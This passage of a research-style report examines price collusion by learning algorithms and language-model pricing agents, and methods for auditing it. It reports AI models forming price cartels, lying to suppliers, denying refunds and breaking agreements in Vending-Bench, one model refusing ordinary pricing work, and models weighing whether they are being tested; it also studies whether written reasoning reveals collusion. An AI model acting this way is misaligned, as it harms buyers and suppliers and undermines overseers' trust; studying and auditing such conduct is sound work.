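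Some remedies would work during training. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator may be able to prevent seemingly collusive outcomes by intervening while agents learn, or by making them learn separately. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the operator of an automated market can break the link between agents' errors by telling them enough about what other choices would have earned. An online marketplace could give this information to sellers that can't calculate it themselves. The information would be less effective against agents that have learned to punish, because Asker and colleagues' patient agents kept prices above the competitive level even when they could calculate the profit from every alternative.

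## Language models told to maximize profit

A Q-learning agent needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a price, and what it learns applies to one market and one set of rivals. A language model can start setting prices after reading a paragraph of instructions, and it can also write to competitors if given an email account. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

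A language model has also learned textbook economics from its training text, which could push prices up or down. Asker and colleagues found that Q-learning agents charged much less once they were given the rule that a lower price never reduces sales. A language model starts with this rule, but its training text also contains warnings that price wars destroy profits.

### Two sellers and two prompts

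Fish and colleagues used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. The two sellers were separate copies of GPT-4. In every period, each model received its instructions, its cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of history showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received the notes it had written the period before, because it otherwise retains nothing between calls. It then wrote new notes and set a price.

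The model didn't know the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program, and the two sellers could communicate only through their prices. A run lasted 300 periods, which would take 25 hours instead of years if prices changed every five minutes.

The researchers tested five models, each as the only seller in a market, and chose GPT-4, the only one to find the most profitable price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, explaining in one refusal that its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

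Both prompts in the main experiment told the model that its top priority was long-run profit and that it should explore many strategies. They differed in what came next:

- The first prompt added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

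Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second prompt, sellers charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods, a collusion index of 0.48. With the first, they charged significantly more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their profits were close to the monopoly level.

When asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, fresh agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the second prompt didn't lower prices by teaching the model anything new. Telling the model to prefer early profit to later profit, which should make collusion harder, left the average price at 1.69.

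Small changes in prompt wording also affected profits when the models were bidders. In a repeated auction, two models told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments each kept 11.5 percent of the item's value as profit. When reminded that higher bids win more often, they kept 0.6 percent.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4, using the first prompt, and prices were again high. The average price was 1.79, a collusion index of 0.70, but the sellers gained only 43 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, they would have gained about 89 percent, so some runs probably ended with prices that were far apart or high enough to reduce the sellers' own profits.

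In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reran the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to significantly higher prices than the second, but this time the two prompts did not both lead to high prices. The final price was above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt and 29 percent with the second. The average price with the second prompt was below the competitive level.

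### Fear of a price war

GPT-4's notes suggest why it held back from undercutting. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's notes may not drive its decisions, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing the notes changed the prices. They rewound finished runs to an early period, erased an agent's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Inserting a sentence about undercutting instead lowered them by 0.038. Both versions erased the old notes, so the difference between them came from the inserted sentence.

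The agents responded weakly to each other's prices. With the first prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other then cut its own by 1 cent on average. About half of any price change carried over to the next period. These averages imply that a permanent 10-cent cut by one seller would eventually lead its rival to cut its price by about 2 cents.

That isn't enough to make undercutting unprofitable. If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 0.327 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.70 and its rival drops only to 1.78, the first earns 0.345. These averages come from ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a harsher response. But they suggest that, besides effective punishment and failure to learn, prices may be high because sellers are avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have fought.

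Language models can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had pairs of identical models choose how much of two goods to produce. Each seller could make a different good more cheaply, at a cost of 40 rather than 50. Under ordinary competition, both would sell both goods at a price of about 63. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each seller stopped making the good that cost it more and never resumed, although doing so would have been profitable in the short run. Consumer surplus fell to 73 percent of its competitive level, close to the 67 percent that two separate monopolies would leave.

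Some specialization saves money when costs differ this much. But Lin and colleagues found the same division when the costs were 49 and 50, where cost savings explain little of it.

### When sellers use different models

Competing companies may buy pricing tools built on different models, or give the same model different goals and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the grim-trigger condition to a rival that may miss a price cut. If undercutting brings a one-time gain g, punishment costs L in every later period, and the rival notices with probability ρ, the threat works when the discount factor satisfies

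δ ≥ g / (g + ρL)

In the two-seller market, the threshold of 0.39 rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half of price cuts and to 0.86 if it notices one in ten. Collusion should therefore be harder when one seller is impatient or can't see the other's prices.

They tested this in the same simulated market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, running each pairing ten times:

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
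|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| One patient, one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| One that sees its rival's prices, one that doesn't | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| A language model and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| A language model and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| A larger and a smaller DeepSeek model | 1.78 | 0.67 |

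Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model held a steady high price, and the smaller one learned to follow. The two Q-learning rows may understate the average price, because those runs never settled and Keppo and colleagues report only the lower of the two final prices.

They also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but they understate how high prices stayed. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. By the demand formula, it is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. With three sellers, the models charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for that number of sellers. With four, they charged 1.63, which is 23 percent above the competitive price instead of the reported 11 percent.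 With five, they never settled on a price, but even the lowest final price averaged 1.51, about 15 percent above the competitive level.

A check with GPT-5-mini was even less reassuring. Two patient copies charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that they gained little from it. Pairing a patient copy with an impatient one lowered the price to 2.00, at which the sellers would earn almost the full monopoly profit. The mismatch therefore increased the sellers' profits even though buyers paid less.

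Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from four companies in a market with four sellers. All were the cheapest models on offer, with reasoning set to a minimum: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each received a shortened form of the first prompt from the GPT-4 experiment. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05:

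| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% |
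| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Prices in the all-GPT market drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away. This market was the worst for buyers, and its sellers earned less than they would have under competition. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half of the competitive profit, but the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

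Lee concludes that mixing models doesn't by itself reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in same-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Two combinations that included Gemini were more profitable than the same-model markets of the models they combined, and the market with one of each model was less profitable. None of these differences remained significant after a correction for testing seven combinations.

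Prices followed a different pattern from profits. In every combination of models, the average price was below the average of the corresponding same-model markets. The gap was only 0.02 for Gemini and Claude, but 0.67 when all four models competed. Much of the drop comes from avoiding the extremely high prices of the GPT-only and Gemini-only markets, and Lee's significance tests cover profits, not prices. Buyers still benefit, though, when prices fall from extremely high to high.

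Gemini always opened at 3.00 and settled at the highest price, but DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's rivals priced a few cents below it and took its customers. Beyond the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its price after only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude after 18 percent. As with GPT-4, prices stayed high with little sign that the models punished undercutting.

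The information an agent sees may matter as much as the model it runs on. *How language model agents reshape price competition* studied two sellers of identical goods whose buyers always choose the lower price. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every round kept prices high. When both sellers instead used models that saw only a summary of their own results and every 25 rounds chose a range of prices to draw from, prices ended close to cost.

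The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with differing goods. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices most. Whether the model named one price or a range made little difference.

Sellers have a reason to adopt even the competitive setup. Over 2,000 rounds, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit against four conventional learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Its advantage therefore came partly from speed. An algorithm that could calculate what every alternative price would have earned made 71 percent of the combined profit against a language model with the full price history.

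In the paper's experiments, when two language models with different setups competed, one sometimes posted a high price and let the other sell just below it. Every so often, the first cut its price to win back customers, then returned to the high price. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost.

All three papers found supracompetitive prices in some markets where the sellers differed, but their results conflict on how much those differences protect buyers. The more consistent finding, from two of the three, is that prices fall when a seller can't see what its rival charges.

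### When the sellers can talk

In the experiments so far, sellers could signal only through prices or quantities. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which some sellers could also send private messages. Three to eight agents each bought goods at a wholesale price of 10 and resold them, trying to maximize their own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

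Even without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed down to 10, and the account doesn't give the price they matched. The written price floors are much clearer evidence because they are the kind of express agreement that American courts look for.

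Anthropic attributes part of the problem to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so it may be that no seller ever defects from a cartel. Similarity doesn't always help a cartel, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others, agents that could communicate all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

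*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* gave LLM sellers in a simulated auction an optional chat channel and a single goal of maximizing total profit over the session. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One seller proposed that they all ask for 63, the highest price a buyer would pay, in the next cycle. The prompt described the agent as purely an execution algorithm, which may have discouraged the models from questioning the goal.

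### A year in the vending business

Models do little in pricing games except set prices, but in Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, they run a small simulated business. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model operates a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The headline score is an average over five runs. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

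The results changed clearly at the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a $500 starting balance into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500, according to Futurism. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it also avoided giving refunds.

Later models didn't simply become better or worse behaved:

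| Model | Conduct in Vending-Bench or the Arena |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Turned down collusion, citing ethics |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Formed a cartel, denied refunds, lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | Denied refunds, lied to suppliers |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Turned down collusion as risky and largely stopped deceiving suppliers |
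| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Proposed collusion and lied to a supplier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the April comparison, citing Andon Labs' results, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). If the comparison is right, a model can win without cheating anyone. But the title of Andon Labs' next post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance*, suggests that better conduct did lower Claude's performance.

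The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

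In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in a vending simulation that covered one year. They emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who quotes TechCrunch.

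If every customer buys from the cheapest machine, undercutting the other two sellers by one cent nearly triples Sol's profit. When all three charge 2.15, each makes 65 cents per sale on a third of the sales. If Sol alone drops to 2.14, it makes 64 cents on all of them.

Opus 5 agreed to fix prices but secretly lowered its own, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

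A list of broken promises is a poor measure of harm to buyers. Sol and Opus 5 were dishonest with their fellow cartel members, but breaking a price-fixing agreement makes drinks cheaper, so buyers would have paid more if both had kept their word. Refusing to refund a faulty product harms the customer directly. Lies to suppliers hurt the suppliers first, and whether any of the savings reach customers depends on how hard the sellers compete.

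The accounts mostly describe striking episodes, and a few runs per model can't show how often each kind of behavior occurs. Developers have also released newer models since July.

### Did the prompt ask for it?

Opus 4.6's instructions in Vending-Bench were to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). A person given that instruction by an employer might take it as permission to cheat. On that reading, the test measures obedience to a ruthless order and is weak evidence of how a model would run an ordinary shop.

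The objection is somewhat convincing for the lies and the refunds, but much less so for high prices. Fish and colleagues asked only for long-run profit, which is a very ordinary goal for a company to give a pricing agent, and Lee's prompt was no harsher. Some deception also appears without a ruthless prompt, as with the GPT-5.1 repair experts described earlier.

The instruction to do whatever it takes also can't explain the differences between models. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8 both declined to collude in a test that rewards only money. A model can therefore interpret such an instruction as doing whatever it takes within the rules, and a company would want to know in advance whether its model does.

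### Did the models know it was a simulation?

According to Manthorpe, Opus 4.6 worked out that its business was simulated. A model that is honest with real customers might still bluff in a game where bluffing hurts nobody, as an honest person does at poker. If so, the simulation would make the model look less honest than it is with real customers.

Knowing that it is in a simulation can make a model behave worse or better, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes both effects. Sometimes the model could excuse bad conduct because no real people were involved. At other times, it considered what penalties the designers might have programmed. It turned down one offer to raise prices because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules".

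Sonnet 4.5 had given a different reason: "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Both models refused to collude, so counting cartels would not distinguish them. But if their stated reasons were the real ones, which they may not be, they could behave very differently in a market where nobody was likely to catch them.

Simulation awareness therefore doesn't show that the misconduct would disappear in a real business, or that the good conduct would continue there. The best test would be a real shop with real customers. Project Deal used real belongings, but it measured how well agents bargained, not whether they cheated. The abstract pricing games give a model fewer signs that it is in a simulation, because the prompt describes a seller, a cost and a history of prices, much as a real pricing tool might.

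### Conduct from a prompt and conduct from training

Unlike the Q-learning agents, the language models in these pricing games were not trained on the profits they earned. Their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, stayed fixed, and only text carried over from one period to the next. Their behavior came from the prompt, the history they were shown, and their earlier training.

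The experiments partly separate the prompt's influence from the model's. Fish and colleagues kept the model fixed and found that changing the prompt moved prices substantially. Lee kept the prompt fixed and found that changing the model moved them even more. Claude sellers always opened at exactly 2.50 and Gemini sellers at exactly 3.00, before seeing any sales. Habits like these must come from earlier training, even if nobody intended to teach them.

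It is unclear where the models' aversion to price wars comes from. Fish and colleagues point out that models may learn it from public writing about competition, including court cases and research papers on collusion. If so, more antitrust cases against pricing software could give later models more examples of collusion to learn from.

Whether conduct comes from a prompt or from training on rewards affects how easily an owner can correct it. An owner can change a sentence in the prompt and see the effect in the next period, at least with a model that responds as GPT-4 did. Conduct learned from rewards is harder to remove by changing the prompt. El and Zou told their sales models to stay truthful, but misrepresentation still rose after training on customers' choices.

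A company could combine the two by training a language model on its own profits. In *Learning to Sell*, such training more than doubled the share of the available margin that a model captured from simulated buyers, but the model had no competitors. With rivals in the market, training might lower prices by teaching a model that most undercutting goes unpunished. It might also teach the model to punish undercutting properly.

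## Audits that detect exploitation and collusion

Researchers could calculate the competitive price in the simulated markets because they had chosen the costs and demand. An auditor of a real market usually knows neither. What an audit can establish depends mostly on what the auditor can see, which may be displayed prices, the offers different shoppers get, a seller's records, or the reasoning a language model writes before setting a price.

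### Market prices alone

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study what happened when stations adopted pricing software, which became widely available in 2017. No public list of the stations that used it existed, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing had suddenly changed.

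Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article with the same title. It tracks four habits:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
- how quickly it responds to a rival's change
- how strongly its price reacts to jumps in the cost of crude oil
- how strongly its price reacts to local weather

For each habit, the researchers found the week when a station's behavior changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

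Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station may buy software when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidize the software, but is unlikely to do so because of events at one station. With this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The estimate would be wrong if the brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

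Higher margins don't by themselves point to weaker competition, since software that predicts demand better could raise them too. But better prediction should also help a station with no local rivals. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), makes that comparison:

| Stations in the postcode area | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One, which adopts | Not statistically significant |
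| Two, one of which adopts | None |
| Two, both of which adopt | +38%, or 3.2 cents per litre |

The increase in the bottom row adds about 1.60 euros to the margin on a 50-litre tank. Among stations without local rivals, the highest prices fell after adoption.

The pattern of results is more certain than the exact numbers. The estimated average effect of adoption rose from 9 percent in the draft to 15 percent in the later version, while the share of stations counted as adopters fell from 30 to 20 percent. For markets with two or three stations that all adopt, Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40 percent, but the description of a later talk by Ershov (2024) gives 30 percent. The published abstract confirms that margins rose only at stations with rivals, and in these small markets only if every station adopted.

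The draft also reports that margins started to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Each station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The researchers interpret this as the software learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

That reading is plausible, but prices alone can't prove it. Ordinary competitors also match price cuts, and the Q-learning agents that researchers froze and tested responded to cuts without deterring every profitable departure from the high price. The data also don't show whether two rivals used the same supplier's software. If they did, the supplier might have pooled their information, which is a different problem from two programs learning separately. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out who uses what,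 and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

### Matched shoppers

When each user sees a different price, a database of posted prices is of little use, so an auditor needs several people to ask for the same thing at the same moment.

Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, audited Instacart's prices. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers joined live tests in four US cities. Gardner and Gedye (2026), who presented the investigation to a United Nations working group, describe five experiments in September 2025. Volunteers put the same products from the same store into their online carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. This rules out the usual reasons for a price difference, such as a sale that ended an hour earlier.

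At one store in Seattle, a box of crackers cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89, a gap of 23 percent, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025). Groundwork estimated that such pricing could cost a family as much as $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it consistently got the higher prices. If the prices were random for each item, it would pay more for some products and less for others, and much of the difference would even out.

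Instacart replied that the tests were "not dynamic pricing" because prices never changed in real time, CBS (2025) reported. It added that retailers have long tested prices in their physical stores, and that ten of its retail partners did so in the app. This reply doesn't contradict the volunteers' finding that different people saw different prices at the same moment, because dynamic pricing usually means prices that change over time.

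The price gaps don't show that Instacart used personal data, either. A randomized test also produces price gaps, but only personalized pricing makes a shopper's chance of seeing $4.89 depend on what the company knows about that shopper. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to check whether certain kinds of shopper get the higher price more often.

That takes more people than finding a gap does. If the volunteers split evenly, each experiment had about 87. Suppose half the shoppers in one experiment saw the higher price, and the auditor compares the 43 or so who usually buy expensive brands with the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 21 percentage points between the two groups. An auditor who compares twenty traits this way should also expect about one to look significant by accident. Pairs of test accounts that differ in a single trait isolate that trait's effect more clearly,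 much as paired questions with and without a sponsor can reveal steering by an assistant.

Randomized tests can still lead to higher prices for everyone. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) says Instacart's program was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, which is the first step toward charging them more. ZipRecruiter raised its single price from $99 to $249 after its randomized test. An auditor comparing matched shoppers would not have flagged the new price, because every customer saw the same one.

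The Instacart report came out on December 9, 2025, and Instacart announced on December 22 that it was ending the program. By then the company also faced a Federal Trade Commission investigation and criticism in Congress, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

### A seller's own records

A regulator with legal powers could ask for more than screenshots, such as a copy of the pricing algorithm. An auditor could run the copy against simulated rivals or pair it with strangers, as in the tests on frozen agents. Hartline and colleagues doubt that this would work well. A real algorithm has too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all, and a company could build one that behaves well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Reading the code is expensive, may expose trade secrets,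 and reveals little if the algorithm is a neural network.

They propose to audit the records of what the algorithm did in the market. For every round, the seller hands over three things:

1. the probability with which the algorithm would have charged each possible price
2. the price it actually charged
3. how much it sold

The auditor also needs a range for the seller's cost per unit, but not the rivals' prices or the demand formula. The auditor uses these records to estimate the seller's swap regret, which is high if the seller keeps passing up profitable price cuts.

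The records contain each day's sales only at the price the seller charged, so the test estimates sales at the other prices by giving more weight to rare prices. If the algorithm charges 4 dollars with a probability of 10 percent and sells 7 units on such a day, the test records 7 / 0.10 = 70 units for that price and zero for every other price. Over 1,000 days, about 100 will have a price of 4 dollars, so the average is 100 × 70 / 1,000 = 7, which matches the actual daily sales at that price.

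### A three-price example

Take the ten-buyer market, where the good costs 1 dollar to make, and let two sellers choose among prices of 2, 4 and 6 dollars. The rival always charges 6. The seller under audit charges 6 on 80 percent of days and each of the other prices on 10 percent:

| Price | Units sold per day | Daily profit | Daily profit at the best price | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 |
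| 4 | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 21 | 0.80 × 8.5 = 6.8 |

The total is 8 dollars a day. Most of it comes from the days at 6 dollars, when the seller could have undercut its rival and won all the customers.

In general, with k possible prices, π(p) for the probability of charging p, and x(p) for the estimated sales at p, the swap regret at an assumed cost c is

R(c) = Σₚ max over q of the average of π(p) × [(q − c)x(q) − (p − c)x(p)]

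The average runs over all rounds. The auditor calculates R(c) for every cost in the allowed range and keeps the lowest result, R, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. If r is the target level of regret, the seller passes when

R + δ ≤ 2r

Here δ is a margin of error. With enough data, a seller will almost certainly pass if its true regret is at most r, and almost certainly fail if its true regret is at least 2r at every allowed cost.

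Suppose r is 1 dollar a day, so the limit is 2, and there is enough data to make δ negligible. If each seller charges its usual price on 80 percent of days, and its rival is at the same price, the results are:

| Usual price of both sellers | Costs the auditor allows | Swap regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | Pass |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | Pass |
| 6 | 1 | 8.0 | Fail |
| 6 | 1 to 3 | 1.6 | Pass |

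A seller charging 4 dollars passes the audit because its list of prices is short. It gains nothing by dropping to 2, but if it could charge 3, it would earn 16 dollars a day instead of 10.50, and its regret would be well above the limit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* fixes this by adding a penalty, equal to the largest step between prices, when the seller has chosen its own list.

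The problem in the bottom row is harder to fix. A seller with a true cost of about $2.90 would have had little reason to cut its price from $6 to $4, so the records look innocent to an auditor who thinks such a cost is possible.

### How much data the test needs

The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result, with a highest price of P, a smallest probability of m for any price, and an error rate of α, is

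T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

This formula counts sales as a fraction of the potential buyers, so the target of 1 dollar a day becomes 10 cents per buyer. With three prices, a highest price of 6 dollars, a smallest probability of 10 percent and an error rate of 5 percent, T is about 46 million. A seller that set a price every five minutes would need more than 400 years. An online shop that drew a new price for each of a million daily visitors would need about a month and a half.

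A seller with much less data will fail even if it has behaved well, because δ is part of the pass rule. Hartline and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on the seller, but an audit that small shops can't pass would favor large companies. According to the refinement paper, the test suits online markets with very frequent sales, and designing tests that need less data is still an open problem.

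The original test also required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. Many sensible sellers don't, perhaps because they prefer 2.99 to 3.00. The refined test lets sellers leave prices out, but makes the worst-case assumption that each missing price would have sold as much as possible. Since a higher price never sells more, this maximum is the amount sold at the next lower price the seller used, or a sale to every buyer if the seller used no lower price.

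The refined test can be harsh on a competitive seller. Suppose two sellers always charge 2 dollars, and each sells 4.5 units a day and earns 4.50 dollars. The test assumes that a seller could have sold those 4.5 units at 6 dollars, which gives a regret of 18 dollars a day. To pass, the seller has to charge high prices occasionally and show that customers won't pay them. Hartline and colleagues prove that most good algorithms can add such experiments at little cost.

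### Which high prices a regret audit catches

The test does not depend on why a price is high. It detects both a seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war and one that has failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. This is useful when nobody can tell the two apart.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* tested the audit on Q-learning agents with no memory of past prices. Two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 competed for a million rounds, and in most of 100 runs they settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was 0.012, twice an example threshold of 0.006. But if the auditor allowed costs up to 0.30, the estimate fell to 0.003, and the auditor would not have flagged the seller. These comparisons leave out the margin of error. The agents had happened to settle on prices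 that would make sense for a seller with higher costs, even though the researchers had entered the costs correctly.

Better information about costs would help. The refinement suggests that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. A regulator could also investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, but this would make the audit slower and easier to dispute.

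A seller can also exploit a rival that learns naively. In the example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller sets random prices that lead its rival's algorithm to charge almost 1. The first seller earns about 0.37 per round but could earn almost 1 by undercutting, so its swap regret is about 0.6 and it fails the audit. The rival passes if its algorithm has no swap regret, even though it also profits from the high prices. An auditor who checked only the rival would find nothing wrong, so the audit has to cover every seller in the market.

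If all of them pass at their true costs, prices should be close to competitive, which a test of ordinary regret can't guarantee.

Sellers can exploit buyers in several ways and still pass even a perfect regret audit. A monopolist that charges the monopoly price has no regret, because no other price would earn it more. A seller that knows every buyer's willingness to pay and charges exactly that also has no regret. It takes the whole consumer surplus, but no other price would earn it more from any of those buyers. The audit also can't detect a seller that ignores information that would have led it to charge less, such as a hotel that knows demand is low at weekends but keeps the weekday price.

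The test can also raise false alarms, because a seller that prices badly has high regret even if it has never colluded. Hartline and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem, because good pricing algorithms are widely available. But the calculation holds demand fixed in each round, so it would treat a new shop's low prices as a mistake even if they bring customers back. The test also assumes that costs stay constant.

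Regret audits also face a legal objection. In 1988, the American judge Stephen Breyer wrote that courts tolerate parallel pricing because they can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Requiring every seller to pass a regret audit would come close to such an order, since a seller would fail if it kept its price high because it correctly expected rivals to match any cut. Hartline and colleagues reply that such an order is now practical for software, because algorithms with no swap regret exist and work whatever rivals do.

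### The model's reasoning

Unlike older pricing programs, many language models write out their reasoning before setting a price. A sentence about keeping prices high together would be an obvious warning sign. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this reasoning reliably indicates what the models do.

Lee and Park tested nine models in the simulated market from the pricing experiments. Each run used two or three copies of the same model as sellers and lasted 300 rounds. The models received only the previous round's prices and their own total profit, and they explained their reasoning before each decision. Lee and Park then compared the explanations with the prices in two ways.

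Structural faithfulness measures whether a model's explanations are right about what influences what. With two sellers, another language model read the explanations and listed every causal claim, such as "my competitor's price affects my demand". Statistical tests on the actual prices, sales and profits showed which influences were present. The score is 1 if the claims match the test results exactly.

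Intent faithfulness measures whether a model's stated attitude matches its conduct. Lee and Park used a keyword search to classify each explanation as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was close. The intent gap is 0 if the two sets of labels have the same proportions and 1 if they have no labels in common.

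| Model | Profit gain with three sellers | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −55% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −59% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −68% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −157% | 0.67 | 0.35 |
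| Gemma 9B | Not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |

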